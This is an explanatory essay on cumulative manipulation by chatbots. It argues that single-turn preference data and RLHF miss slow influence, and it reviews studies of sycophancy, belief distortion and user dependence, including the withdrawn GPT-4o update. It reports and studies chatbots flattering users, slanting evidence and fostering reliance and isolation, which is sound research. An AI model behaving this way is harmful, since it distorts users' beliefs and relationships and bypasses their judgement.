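# Cumulative manipulation across conversations and how to train language models against it

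## What preference data records and what cumulative manipulation is

Cumulative manipulation is influence by a chatbot or other conversation partner that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement and becomes substantial only over many exchanges. One flattering reply changes little, but similar flattery every evening for two months can change what a person believes about a relative, leave them with fewer people to talk to, or alter what they want. Someone who checked the replies one at a time might not object to any of them. This matters for training chatbots because most of the human judgements used in training assess one reply at a time.

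Some vocabulary first. A turn, as *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable chatbot behaviour, defines it, is one user message together with the reply that follows. A session is one sitting of conversation, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of turns, within one session or across many. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on longer conversations, write a trajectory as

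τ = (q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, …, q_T, r_T)

where q_t stands for what the language model receives at turn t and r_t for its reply. The model acts as a policy, a rule that gives every possible reply a probability given the conversation so far. The survey adds a hidden state s_t, which summarises the user's goals and the progress of the talk, and lets the next state depend on the reply:

s_{t+1} ~ P(· | s_t, r_t)

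That state is called the user state if it includes the user's beliefs, preferences, mood and reliance on the chatbot. The formula then describes a person whom the replies can change.

### How comparisons tune a chat model

A language model is first trained to continue text, then trained further to act as an assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method in its title, RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores replies. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher scores. RLHF is now only one part of this further training, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, describes human feedback as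 central even though developers now add much synthetic data.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest published account of how preference data is collected, though it is old. The researchers hired crowdworkers to chat with Anthropic's early models about anything they liked. At each turn the worker saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and wrote the next message. A conversation typically gave about four comparisons. The researchers mostly left the meaning of "helpful" to the workers' intuition. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but expected little fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with links that did not work.

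To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, state like this:

P(y ≻ y′ | c) = σ(r(c, y) − r(c, y′)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here c is the conversation history, y and y′ are two replies to it, and r is the score. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. This probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if y scores one point higher. Training the reward model adjusts its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between the scores of replies to the same history are meaningful.

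In the last step, the policy writes replies to many histories, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more probable. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score when the policy moves far from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want and the policy can overfit to its errors. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, uses no separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. It learns from the same pairs, so it has no more information about later turns than a reward model does.

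### Why long conversations still give single-turn data

Single-turn preference data record which of two or more replies to the same conversation history a rater preferred. They are called single-turn because the rater compares single replies, though the history may run to dozens of turns.

In Bai and colleagues' interface, the worker had to choose one reply "with which to proceed". The chosen reply joined the history, the rejected one was dropped, and the next comparison started from there. Nobody wrote a follow-up to the rejected reply, so the data contain no second branch to compare with the first. Lambert describes this convention as the traditional one and says that each turn becomes a "single prompt" at training time, so four comparisons from one conversation enter training as four separate problems.

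*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. It contains 40,476 comparisons with an average of 3.5 turns of context, and annotators gave a preference on the last reply only. Two details of the procedure matter for studying slow influence. First, the user messages came from real conversations with ChatGPT, but the researchers replaced ChatGPT's intermediate replies with text from other models. Users' later messages therefore respond to replies that are no longer there, and the dataset doesn't record how anyone reacted to the replies it does contain. Second, the researchers dropped items on which even the three most similar ratings were far apart, partly because such disagreement suggested that the task was too subjective. This filter seems likely to have removed items such as advice about a family quarrel.

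Li and colleagues distinguish between static and interactive settings. In a static setting, the transcript is fixed in advance, so the model's reply has no effect on what comes next. In an interactive setting, the next message depends on the reply. That message can come from a person or from a user simulator, which is a language model or program that plays the user. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers chatted in an interactive setting, but the record of their chats used for training was static.

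Some preference data does cover whole conversations. *InterMT* (2025) collected 32,459 human preference annotations on conversations that mix text and images, and asked for judgements on each turn and on the conversation as a whole. Lang and colleagues compared pairs of complete conversations between a teacher and a student, which they generated with Google's Gemini. They did this because a rater often can't tell whether a clarifying question is better than a direct answer without seeing what the user does next. They used the comparisons for multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which the policy holds whole conversations and is rewarded for how they go. This training has a longer horizon, meaning that the reward counts a reply's effects further into the future. In their notation, ordinary RLHF has a horizon of one step.

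Neither project follows a real person from one session to the next. Large companies publish little about the data they collect today, so the claim that preference data is usually single-turn rests on open datasets and on what researchers have chosen to describe. The claim is consistent with a remark by Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. Each record contains a conversation history, some replies and a choice, but not what the user believed a month later.

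### Manipulation and honest persuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts, reasons and evidence and succeeds only if these hold up when the person examines them. Manipulation works by getting around or weakening the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

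A working test is whether the influence works through the person's judgement or bypasses it. Suppose a woman suspects that her sister left her out of a family lunch on purpose. "She invited your cousin on Monday and had your number all week" is evidence the woman can weigh. "You have always been the one who sees through people" bypasses her judgement, because it may make her surer even though it has no bearing on the sister.

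The test is harder to apply to replies that are true but one-sided. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, even the control group, who read information cards and did not talk to the model, got cards that favoured one option, so the baseline was itself one-sided. Listeners can discount what an open advocate says, but a user who takes a chatbot for a neutral adviser doesn't know to do so. It therefore seems right to count a chatbot's steady, undisclosed selection of evidence as bypassing the user's judgement, though not everyone will agree. Many of the replies at issue in cumulative manipulation are true but one-sided in this way.

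Definitions of manipulation also differ on intent. Akbulut and colleagues include "deliberately" in theirs, while *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper of legal and technical recommendations, considers incentives and covertness alongside intent. Incentive is the most practical of these for developers because they can check whether the training reward went up when the influence worked. It is unclear whether a language model intends anything in the ordinary sense. Requiring intent would also exclude the case that worries people most, a model that picked up a slant because raters liked it.

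Akbulut and colleagues argue that the process of manipulation always wrongs the person, whatever the outcome, and that whether the outcome is harmful is a separate question. They point out that Article 5 of the EU AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Process and outcome can diverge, since in nine studies with 10,101 participants the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's replies did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The Act is fairly broad on both intent and time. Its official text, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, covers systems with "the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting behaviour and includes "harms that may be accumulated over time".

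### Belief, reliance and preference

Influence can build up steadily, with each conversation making a person a little more confident in a belief. It can also compound. Sharma and colleagues argue that single instances may look innocuous while repeated ones compound, because a person who acts on a distorted belief ends up in situations that reflect it. For example, a woman who has come to suspect her sister of ill will might skip her sister's birthday. If the sister then turns cold, the woman has real evidence of ill will. By that stage, an assistant could report only facts and still confirm a belief that its earlier replies helped to create.

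What builds up can be a belief, a reliance or a preference, and it pays to keep them apart because they need different evidence.

Drift of belief is the easiest kind to define. The person's confidence in something rises or falls by more than the evidence she has seen justifies. Many beliefs can be checked against the facts, at least in principle.

Growing reliance means the person turns to the assistant more often, or for more kinds of decision, and turns less to her own judgement or other people. More use alone doesn't show that she is being harmed. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a traveller who gets satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars, which they don't regard as a loss of power over one's life. Reliance becomes a concern when it weakens something the person needs to see her situation accurately or act on her own values, such as her friendship with someone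 who would have told her she was being unfair.

Changes in preference are the hardest to judge, because there is no outside fact to compare a preference with and people often change their minds about their families for good reasons. The woman may begin by wanting to make peace and end by wanting distance. She may also come to prefer an assistant that takes her side, and then rate it higher for doing so. Such preferences are influenceable, meaning that the system can change the standard by which people judge it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* nonetheless urges lawmakers to extend the Act's term "behaviour" to cover preferences, on the ground that each causally influences the other.

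### The sister example

The woman and her sister are invented, and any numbers about them are illustrative. Each evening she opens a chat and talks about their quarrel. The assistant remembers the earlier sessions. Its replies are warm and contain no outright falsehoods, but each slightly favors her version of events. When she mentions that her sister took a day to answer a message, the assistant says that the silence must have hurt and that it fits what she has described before. A different reply might have added that people take a day to answer for many reasons. A rater comparing the two could reasonably pick the warmer one.

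The case is ordinary. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as liable to distort a user's picture of reality, the distortion was most often about what someone outside the conversation thinks or feels.

Two quantities describe how she changes. The first is her confidence, from 0 to 100, that her sister acts out of malice. It starts at 30 and tracks drift of belief. The second is the number of people besides the assistant she consults about the quarrel in a week. It starts at four (her husband, two friends and an aunt), and a fall roughly indicates growth of reliance on the assistant. Her wish to make peace may also change, but it is not measured.

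Neither figure alone would be enough to blame the assistant. Her confidence could rise because the sister did something unkind, and the friends might be tired of the story. Blaming the replies would require knowing what would have happened to the same woman over the same weeks with an assistant that did not favor one side.

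## Why comparisons of single responses miss influence that builds up

Single-turn preference data can't show how the same woman would have fared over two months with a different assistant. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. Training on ratings and pairwise choices assumes that what people prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them later. The paper uses "alignment myopia" to mean relying on that assumption and paying too little attention to what happens afterwards. A rating can register the relief that a chatbot's advice about a quarrel may bring tonight, but not how the advice may distort the user's sense of her own responsibility for the quarrel over months.

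Their argument covers more than manipulation. Some of the harms they list, such as the loss of professional skills, could follow from an assistant that never slants its answers, and they accept that training methods are only one cause among several. "Short-term feedback" is also too coarse a diagnosis for cumulative manipulation. It groups together five failures with different mechanisms, and a developer could fix one and still have the other four.

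### The label covers one reply

When a rater compares two replies to the woman's message about the unanswered text, her next message doesn't exist yet. According to *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, labels on intermediate replies can introduce "destructive biases" because the quality of a reply may change dramatically with what comes later in the conversation. "That silence must have hurt" is a good opening if the assistant then asks what else could explain the silence, but a poor one if the assistant says much the same for the next thirty evenings. The rater can't tell which will happen and isn't asked to predict it.

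*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for an optional chatbot mode trained for long-term well-being, argues that the resulting error is systematic. Labels given at the end of a turn overweight whatever soothes the user and keeps the conversation smooth, because those effects are already visible and regret isn't. Replacing the raters would not fix this by itself, since methods that judge replies against written principles still mostly look at isolated outputs, as Denton and colleagues note.

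### The histories come from somewhere else

Single-turn training treats the conversation history as given. Suppose the woman's confidence that her sister is malicious has reached 55. Training scores the policy's reply to her at that point, but the score doesn't account for how the policy's replies on earlier evenings helped raise her confidence to 55.

The histories may also be of the wrong kind. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, work out how far conversations held by a trained policy π can depart from those in a fixed dataset, which some other policy π′ produced. Let ε_t be the difference between the two policies' choices of reply at turn t when both face the same history, and Δ_t the difference between the histories they actually face by then. Then

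Δ_t ≤ ε_0 + ε_1 + … + ε_{t−1}

and the difference in total reward over a conversation of H turns is at most

R_max × [H ε_0 + (H − 1) ε_1 + … + ε_{H−1}]

where R_max is the largest reward possible at one turn. Early differences carry the most weight because they alter every later history. If ε is the same at every turn, the bracket equals εH(H + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. To put a number on it, take two policies that would give the same reply 99.5% of the time (ε = 0.01 in this notation). By the sixtieth turn they could be facing different histories in up to about 30% of conversations.

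This is an upper bound, and the real gap may be far smaller. Wang and colleagues illustrate the gap with a tutoring model trained only on expert transcripts. The model makes a small error that confuses the student, and it has never learned to recover from confusion it caused. In our case, the equivalent of the confused student is a woman who, after forty evenings, has stopped mentioning her sister's side of things. If raters never compared replies to anyone in her position, the reward model's scores for such replies are guesses.

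Adding turns to training data doesn't necessarily capture influence that builds up. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer a question as well after several related exchanges as they do when it comes alone. For nine of the ten models, GPT-4.1 as judge preferred the stand-alone answer to the one given late in a conversation more often than the reverse. Adding 10,000 synthetic conversations to the preference training of a small open model improved this ability, raising its win rate from 35.0% to 41.2%. But a language model wrote the user messages independently of one another, and the researchers then combined them into conversations, partly to avoid conversational drift. The data therefore contains no cumulative influence, because no reply affects the next user message.

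### No comparison spans sessions

An annotator judges each conversation separately, but a user who returns each evening brings the beliefs that the last conversation left her with. To capture this, a comparison would need to cover two series of conversations, each lasting several weeks and both starting with the same person.

Research on real use has a similar gap. Sharma and colleagues examined Claude conversations one at a time to protect privacy. They call this limitation consequential because some inferences, particularly about whether people act on advice, need several conversations. Studies that follow people through diaries or repeated surveys are hard to scale. Denton and colleagues add that the results of such studies are difficult to attribute to particular model behaviour because so much else is happening in people's lives. According to Anderson and colleagues, a model can therefore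 look well aligned in common evaluations and still do harm through "repeated small nudges".

### The rater is a stranger or an interested party

A paid annotator's judgement is steadier than the user's, because no assistant has spent a month telling the annotator that she sees through people. But she sees only two supportive replies to someone who is upset. She has never met the user's sister, and she doesn't know whether the user's confidence was 30 or 50 a month ago.

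The woman knows much more, but her preferences can be influenced, a problem that has its own formal literature. By the second month, an even-handed reply could seem disloyal to her, and her choices would train a reward model to give slanted replies high scores.

Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the replies. Separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. But it would make multi-turn data impractical to collect, because the conversation has to continue in real time. Labels on long conversations therefore tend to come from a participant, who has received all the earlier replies.

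### Each push is too small to notice

To use illustrative numbers, suppose that the assistant gives one slanted reply each evening for sixty evenings and that each reply raises the woman's confidence by 0.5 points, taking her from 30 to 60. Suppose also that 95% of raters would reject the assistant if they saw the whole change and knew that the evidence didn't support it. How many would reject a single evening's reply?

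The Bradley–Terry model gives an answer if the raters' dislike is proportional to the size of the shift. In that model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds of the preference, meaning the natural logarithm of the share who prefer one option divided by the share who prefer the other. For the full shift this is

ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

One sixtieth of that is 0.049, and σ(0.049) is about 0.512. So 51.2% of raters would reject the slanted reply and 48.8% would choose it.

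Telling 51.2% from a coin toss takes a lot of data. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If p is the share who reject the slanted reply, the number of comparisons needed is roughly

n ≈ [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

which comes to about 13,000 for p = 0.5123, the same share to one more decimal place. For whole conversations, where p is 0.95, an exact calculation gives nine. Each of those nine means reading two conversations of sixty exchanges, but that is still only 1,080 exchanges, against 26,000 single replies. Cutting the same shift into 120 smaller steps would roughly quadruple the 13,000 and leave the nine as it was.

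A reward model can pick up faint regularities from less data than a significance test needs, but it will often pick up the wrong ones. With 1,000 such comparisons, the majority would favour the slanted reply about 22% of the time by chance. The figure of 13,000 is for pairs that differ only in slant, whereas real pairs also differ in length, tone and accuracy, and few concern family quarrels. NVIDIA's whole HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, across all subjects, has only about three times that many pairs.

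The assumption that raters dislike slant in proportion to its effect could be wrong in either direction. If raters don't notice slant below some threshold, no number of comparisons will reveal it. If they object to any slanted reply, however small its effect, they will reject it far more often than 51.2% of the time.

### When the slanted reply is also the pleasanter one

In the calculation so far, raters slightly prefer the reply without the slant, which is the correct preference. Suppose they also like the slanted reply a little more for its warmth, by 0.1 in log-odds. On its own, that would give it 52.5% of the choices. The net effect of warmth and dislike of the slant is 0.1 − 0.049 = +0.051, so 51.3% of raters now choose the slanted reply. More data no longer helps, because it only makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong preference.

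Training can then turn a small difference in score into a larger difference in how often the model slants its replies. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in score and β is the strength of the penalty. If slanted replies score 0.05 higher, β is 0.05, and the starting model slants half its replies, the trained model slants about 73% of them.

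Scoring a whole conversation by adding up the scores of sixty such turns doesn't fix this, because the sum is 60 × 0.051, or about +3.06, which corresponds to 95.5% of choices going to the slanted conversation. Labels from people who read whole conversations could do better, depending on how the readers judge them. If they look at where the woman ended up and count the assistant's warmth once, the slanted conversation scores 0.1 − 2.94 = −2.84, and more than nine in ten reject it. If they add up how pleasant each reply was, they get +3.06 again. The pleasantness of the replies and where the woman ended up cancel out when readers give the summed pleasantness about half its full weight.

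Designers of recommender systems, which choose what people see in a feed, have already faced a similar problem. Denton and colleagues describe how platforms moved from counting clicks towards "long-term value" but mostly measured that value by whether people stayed and kept engaging. This still largely measures engagement, over a longer period, and they argue that it can worsen addiction and weakened relationships.

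Judging the outcome is also difficult, because someone has to decide whether a confidence of 60 is worse than 30, and 60 may be better if the sister does act out of malice. Denton and colleagues raise a related worry about paternalism: people disagree about what a good life is, so a developer who trains for long-term welfare has to choose whose answer to use.

### What people on Claude.ai rated highly

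Sharma and colleagues have the largest body of evidence on whether people like replies that may harm them. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of "disempowerment potential". The assistant might distort the user's picture of reality, the user might hand over moral judgements to it, or the user might hand over decisions and actions that depend on personal values. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

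Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality was the most common of the severe ratings, at 0.076% of conversations. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. The researchers also found signs of actual harm, with distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and actions at odds with the user's values in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably underestimates. Potential distortion of reality usually grew during a conversation, while the other two kinds mostly stayed level. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that the users involved most often seek Claude's guidance actively and repeatedly on emotionally charged decisions.

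The approval ratings come from a separate set of 563,612 interactions, from October 2024 to November 2025, in which users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential scored above that baseline for all three kinds, as did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted against their values scored well below it, partly because regret was one of the signs used to classify them.

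These ratings are limited evidence because people choose whether to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more balanced reply. The pattern held across subject areas, but time could explain some of it. The overall share of positive ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and flagged conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025. Flagged conversations were therefore more likely to come from months when ratings were higher overall, which could account for up to about four percentage points of a difference from the pooled baseline.

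The thumbs data still suggests that judging whole conversations may not be enough when the judges are the people being influenced. The study treats each thumb as a rating of the whole conversation rather than of one reply, and these people seem to favor the conversations that put them at risk.

### What a reward model did with such replies

A reward model trained on more careful judgements might correct for raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 3,600 synthetic conversations that ended with an opening for a disempowering reply, such as a request to confirm a suspicion, and kept the 360 most likely to draw one out. For each, they sampled 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had Claude Opus 4.5 judge whether each reply supported the distortion.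 Then they applied best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. Raising N imitates stronger training against the preference model.

The share of disempowering replies did not change substantially as N grew. The researchers compared this result with those from two idealised scorers, one that always avoided disempowering replies and one that always chose them. The real reward model behaved like neither. It favoured such replies less than the thumbs ratings would suggest, but did little to discourage them, even on prompts designed to elicit them. PRISM-X, a study of tuning models on people's preferences, found that the tuning increased sycophancy.

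The paper includes four pairs of replies in which the disempowering one scored higher. In one pair, a tired user who has a report due and hasn't eaten by 1pm asks the assistant to "just decide for me". A reply made up of orders (stop, eat, then work for 45 minutes) scored 0.838, while one with almost the same advice and a question about what sounds more doable scored −0.139. In the other three pairs, the gap was between 0.40 and 0.69. The researchers picked these pairs to illustrate the problem, so they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs. But if the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, the gaps are several times larger than the 0.1 assumed for warmth in the sister example.

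A label could be correct for a single exchange and still encourage a bad policy. Many people would agree with the reward model's preference in the case of the tired user, since telling someone who is hungry and can't think straight to eat probably helps them. The same reply is harder to accept when it is given every day for a year to a person who has stopped deciding such things for themselves.

### The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

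OpenAI has described a case in which several kinds of short-term evidence failed at once. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to steer training away from sycophancy and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reported OpenAI's initial explanation, which was that it had given too much weight to immediate thumbs-up signals and too little to longer-term patterns.

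In its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

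Almost every check before launch missed the model's sycophancy. The offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed test sets, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, which gave the model to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. No launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI was already researching mirroring and emotional reliance. Some expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the tests liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

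This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and outsiders can't check how much each reward signal contributed. The fault was also obvious enough that OpenAI began reversing the update within days of the rollout, whereas a slant of half a point an evening would give nobody a reason to complain. Thumbs ratings, test sets and A/B comparisons didn't stop flattery that users soon found excessive, so they would be unlikely to stop anything so gradual. But the primary reward signal had apparently been limiting sycophancy until the other changes weakened it, so judging replies can evidently prevent some sycophancy.

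### What a careful rater can catch

Some manipulative replies are bad regardless of what came before them. For example, "You don't need your aunt's opinion on this" tends to isolate the woman, and a rater who has read good guidelines and the whole history should mark it down. The rater only has to apply a rule about kinds of reply, not estimate a half-point change in anyone's confidence. If guidelines raised the share of raters who reject the slanted reply from 51.2% to 60%, the number of comparisons needed would fall from about 13,000 to about 200. That is a strong argument for improving the instructions before trying anything more elaborate.

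Checking every reply also catches more violations than checking only the first. *EUDAIMONIA* includes real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply broke no requirement but a later one did. A test that covers only the first reply would miss all of these violations, which a test of each reply in context might find.

In their experiment, Sharma and colleagues instructed a grader, roughly, to decide whether the final reply supported a distortion and to consider the cumulative effect where there were several replies. They found the grader noisy. It sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, and it sometimes judged two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A policy trained against that grader might learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

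In principle, a policy would not build up an unfair influence if its every reply was fair given everything that had come before, but raters often can't tell whether a reply is fair. Suppose the woman's complaint is justified on thirty of the sixty evenings. A fair assistant agrees with her on those thirty, and a slanted one agrees on forty-four. All thirty of the fair assistant's agreeing replies could appear word for word in the slanted transcript. A rater who marks down agreement penalises the fair assistant as well, and a rater who accepts agreement whenever it sounds reasonable will accept most of the other fourteen. Someone who read all sixty evenings might wonder about the pattern, but to know that forty-four was too many, they would have to know what the sister did, and the transcript has only the woman's account of that.

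## What studies of real users over time show

The woman in the sister example can't live through the same two months with two different assistants, but a randomised trial can make a similar comparison between groups. Researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, follow them for weeks and compare the groups' averages. None of the trials described here tested an assistant that slants its view of a family quarrel, and most measured loneliness, attachment and mood, not beliefs about other people. They are still the best evidence on how much a few weeks of daily conversation changes people.

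### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (anything, a daily personal prompt or a daily impersonal one). The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

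On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Because everyone used a chatbot, the study cannot show what would have happened without one, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so the baseline includes any dependence that formed during that week.

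The clearest pattern is that participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were more dependent on it at the end, lonelier and socialised less, even after adjusting for where they started. Daily use averaged 5.3 minutes and ranged from 1 to almost 28. The coefficient on daily time was largest for dependence (0.10, compared with −0.05 for socialising and 0.03 for loneliness). But participants chose how long to talk. Time with the chatbot may have replaced time with friends, or people whose friendships were fading that month may have talked to it more.

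The evidence for effects of the randomised conditions is weaker. The first version of the paper reported that voice users became less dependent than text users, and that this advantage shrank with heavier use. The abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from the conditions. The first analysis also adjusted for minutes of use, which the conditions changed (4.4 minutes a day with text, 6.2 with the expressive voice). Such an adjustment can produce differences that the assignment didn't cause, so I would not rely on the voice result.

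### Turning a model's warmth up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations, while Llama-3.1-70B wrote its replies. A multiplier, λ, set the dose. At +1 the model was warm, talked about its feelings and claimed to have had personal experiences. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

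In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had one conversation and came back a month later. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal matters or UK policy) and whether the model could draw on earlier chats.

Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because engagement ratings fell for the relationship-seeking models and rose about as much for the relationship-avoiding ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed. A developer who collected preferences on the first day would have overstated the longer-run appeal of relationship-seeking models almost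 threefold, which directly supports the worry about short-term ratings.

While liking fell, several measures of wanting rose. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It grew by about 2 points a week across all conditions, and slightly faster with the warmer models. Most of the growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may be partly a reaction to that.

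Other results bear more closely on the three things that can build up: beliefs, reliance and preferences.

- A month with relationship-seeking models raised belief that AI really is conscious by about 5 points. One conversation had no significant effect.
- Participants who discussed personal matters relied on the model more, meaning that they wanted to bring it their problems between sessions or acted on its advice. The gap over those who discussed policy grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.
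- Relationship-seeking models raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by nearly 6 points. Again, the researchers found no such effect a month after a single conversation.

These are the best experimental signs of accumulation in people, but they are modest. The comparison between one conversation and a month is the weakest because the researchers did not randomise people between the two trials. Letting the model remember earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes, although participants noticed that it remembered.

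Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at +1, where the model's displays of emotion may have put people off. Kirk and colleagues place the median model released in 2025 at about 0.28. Toning down an extremely effusive model could therefore make people more attached to it, and testing only the two extremes would miss the worst setting.

Warmth had no discernible effect on participants' emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health. Participants who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparing warm models with cold ones can't reveal an effect that all chatbots share.

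Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how each person's liking and wanting of the model changed. About 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a signal that dependency is forming. They estimate one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 if the relationship-seeking model also discussed personal matters. But their odds ratio of 1.28 implies that about 21% of people with relationship-avoiding models also showed the pattern. It can't mean much clinically if it is this common among users of a deliberately formal chatbot, and some of it is probably noise in the ratings.

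### Companions, word games and strangers

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, they found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or the perceived effect on relationships. Four weeks later, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey said they had continued after the study, compared with 22% of the Replika users.

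People who saw the chatbot as more human also reported a larger effect on their relationships, usually a helpful one. Nobody randomised how human the chatbot seemed, so this doesn't establish a cause. A comparison of 31 more vulnerable Replika users with 47 others showed no difference in the social effects they reported.

With so few people, these null results rule out only large effects. A trial with about 78 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The comparison of 31 people with 47 has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations.

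UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which 296 new university students each did one daily activity: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a chatbot designed to be supportive, or writing one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, which suggests it was a poor substitute for company but not that it did harm.

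A much larger experiment points to some harm. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a working paper from the research network CESifo that followed 12,365 French adults for 28 days. Half had personal conversations with chatbots and half went about their normal days. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but, compared with the other group, became lonelier and less satisfied with life, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. The article gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and they could be small. A trial with more than 6,000 people per group can detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, which few participants would notice in themselves.

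### Chat logs from people who report harm

Trial participants mostly talk to a chatbot for a few minutes a day under supervision. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied heavy, unsupervised use in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 users. Many of the users came from a support group for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them, and journalists referred some of the others. One of the 19 had died by suicide.

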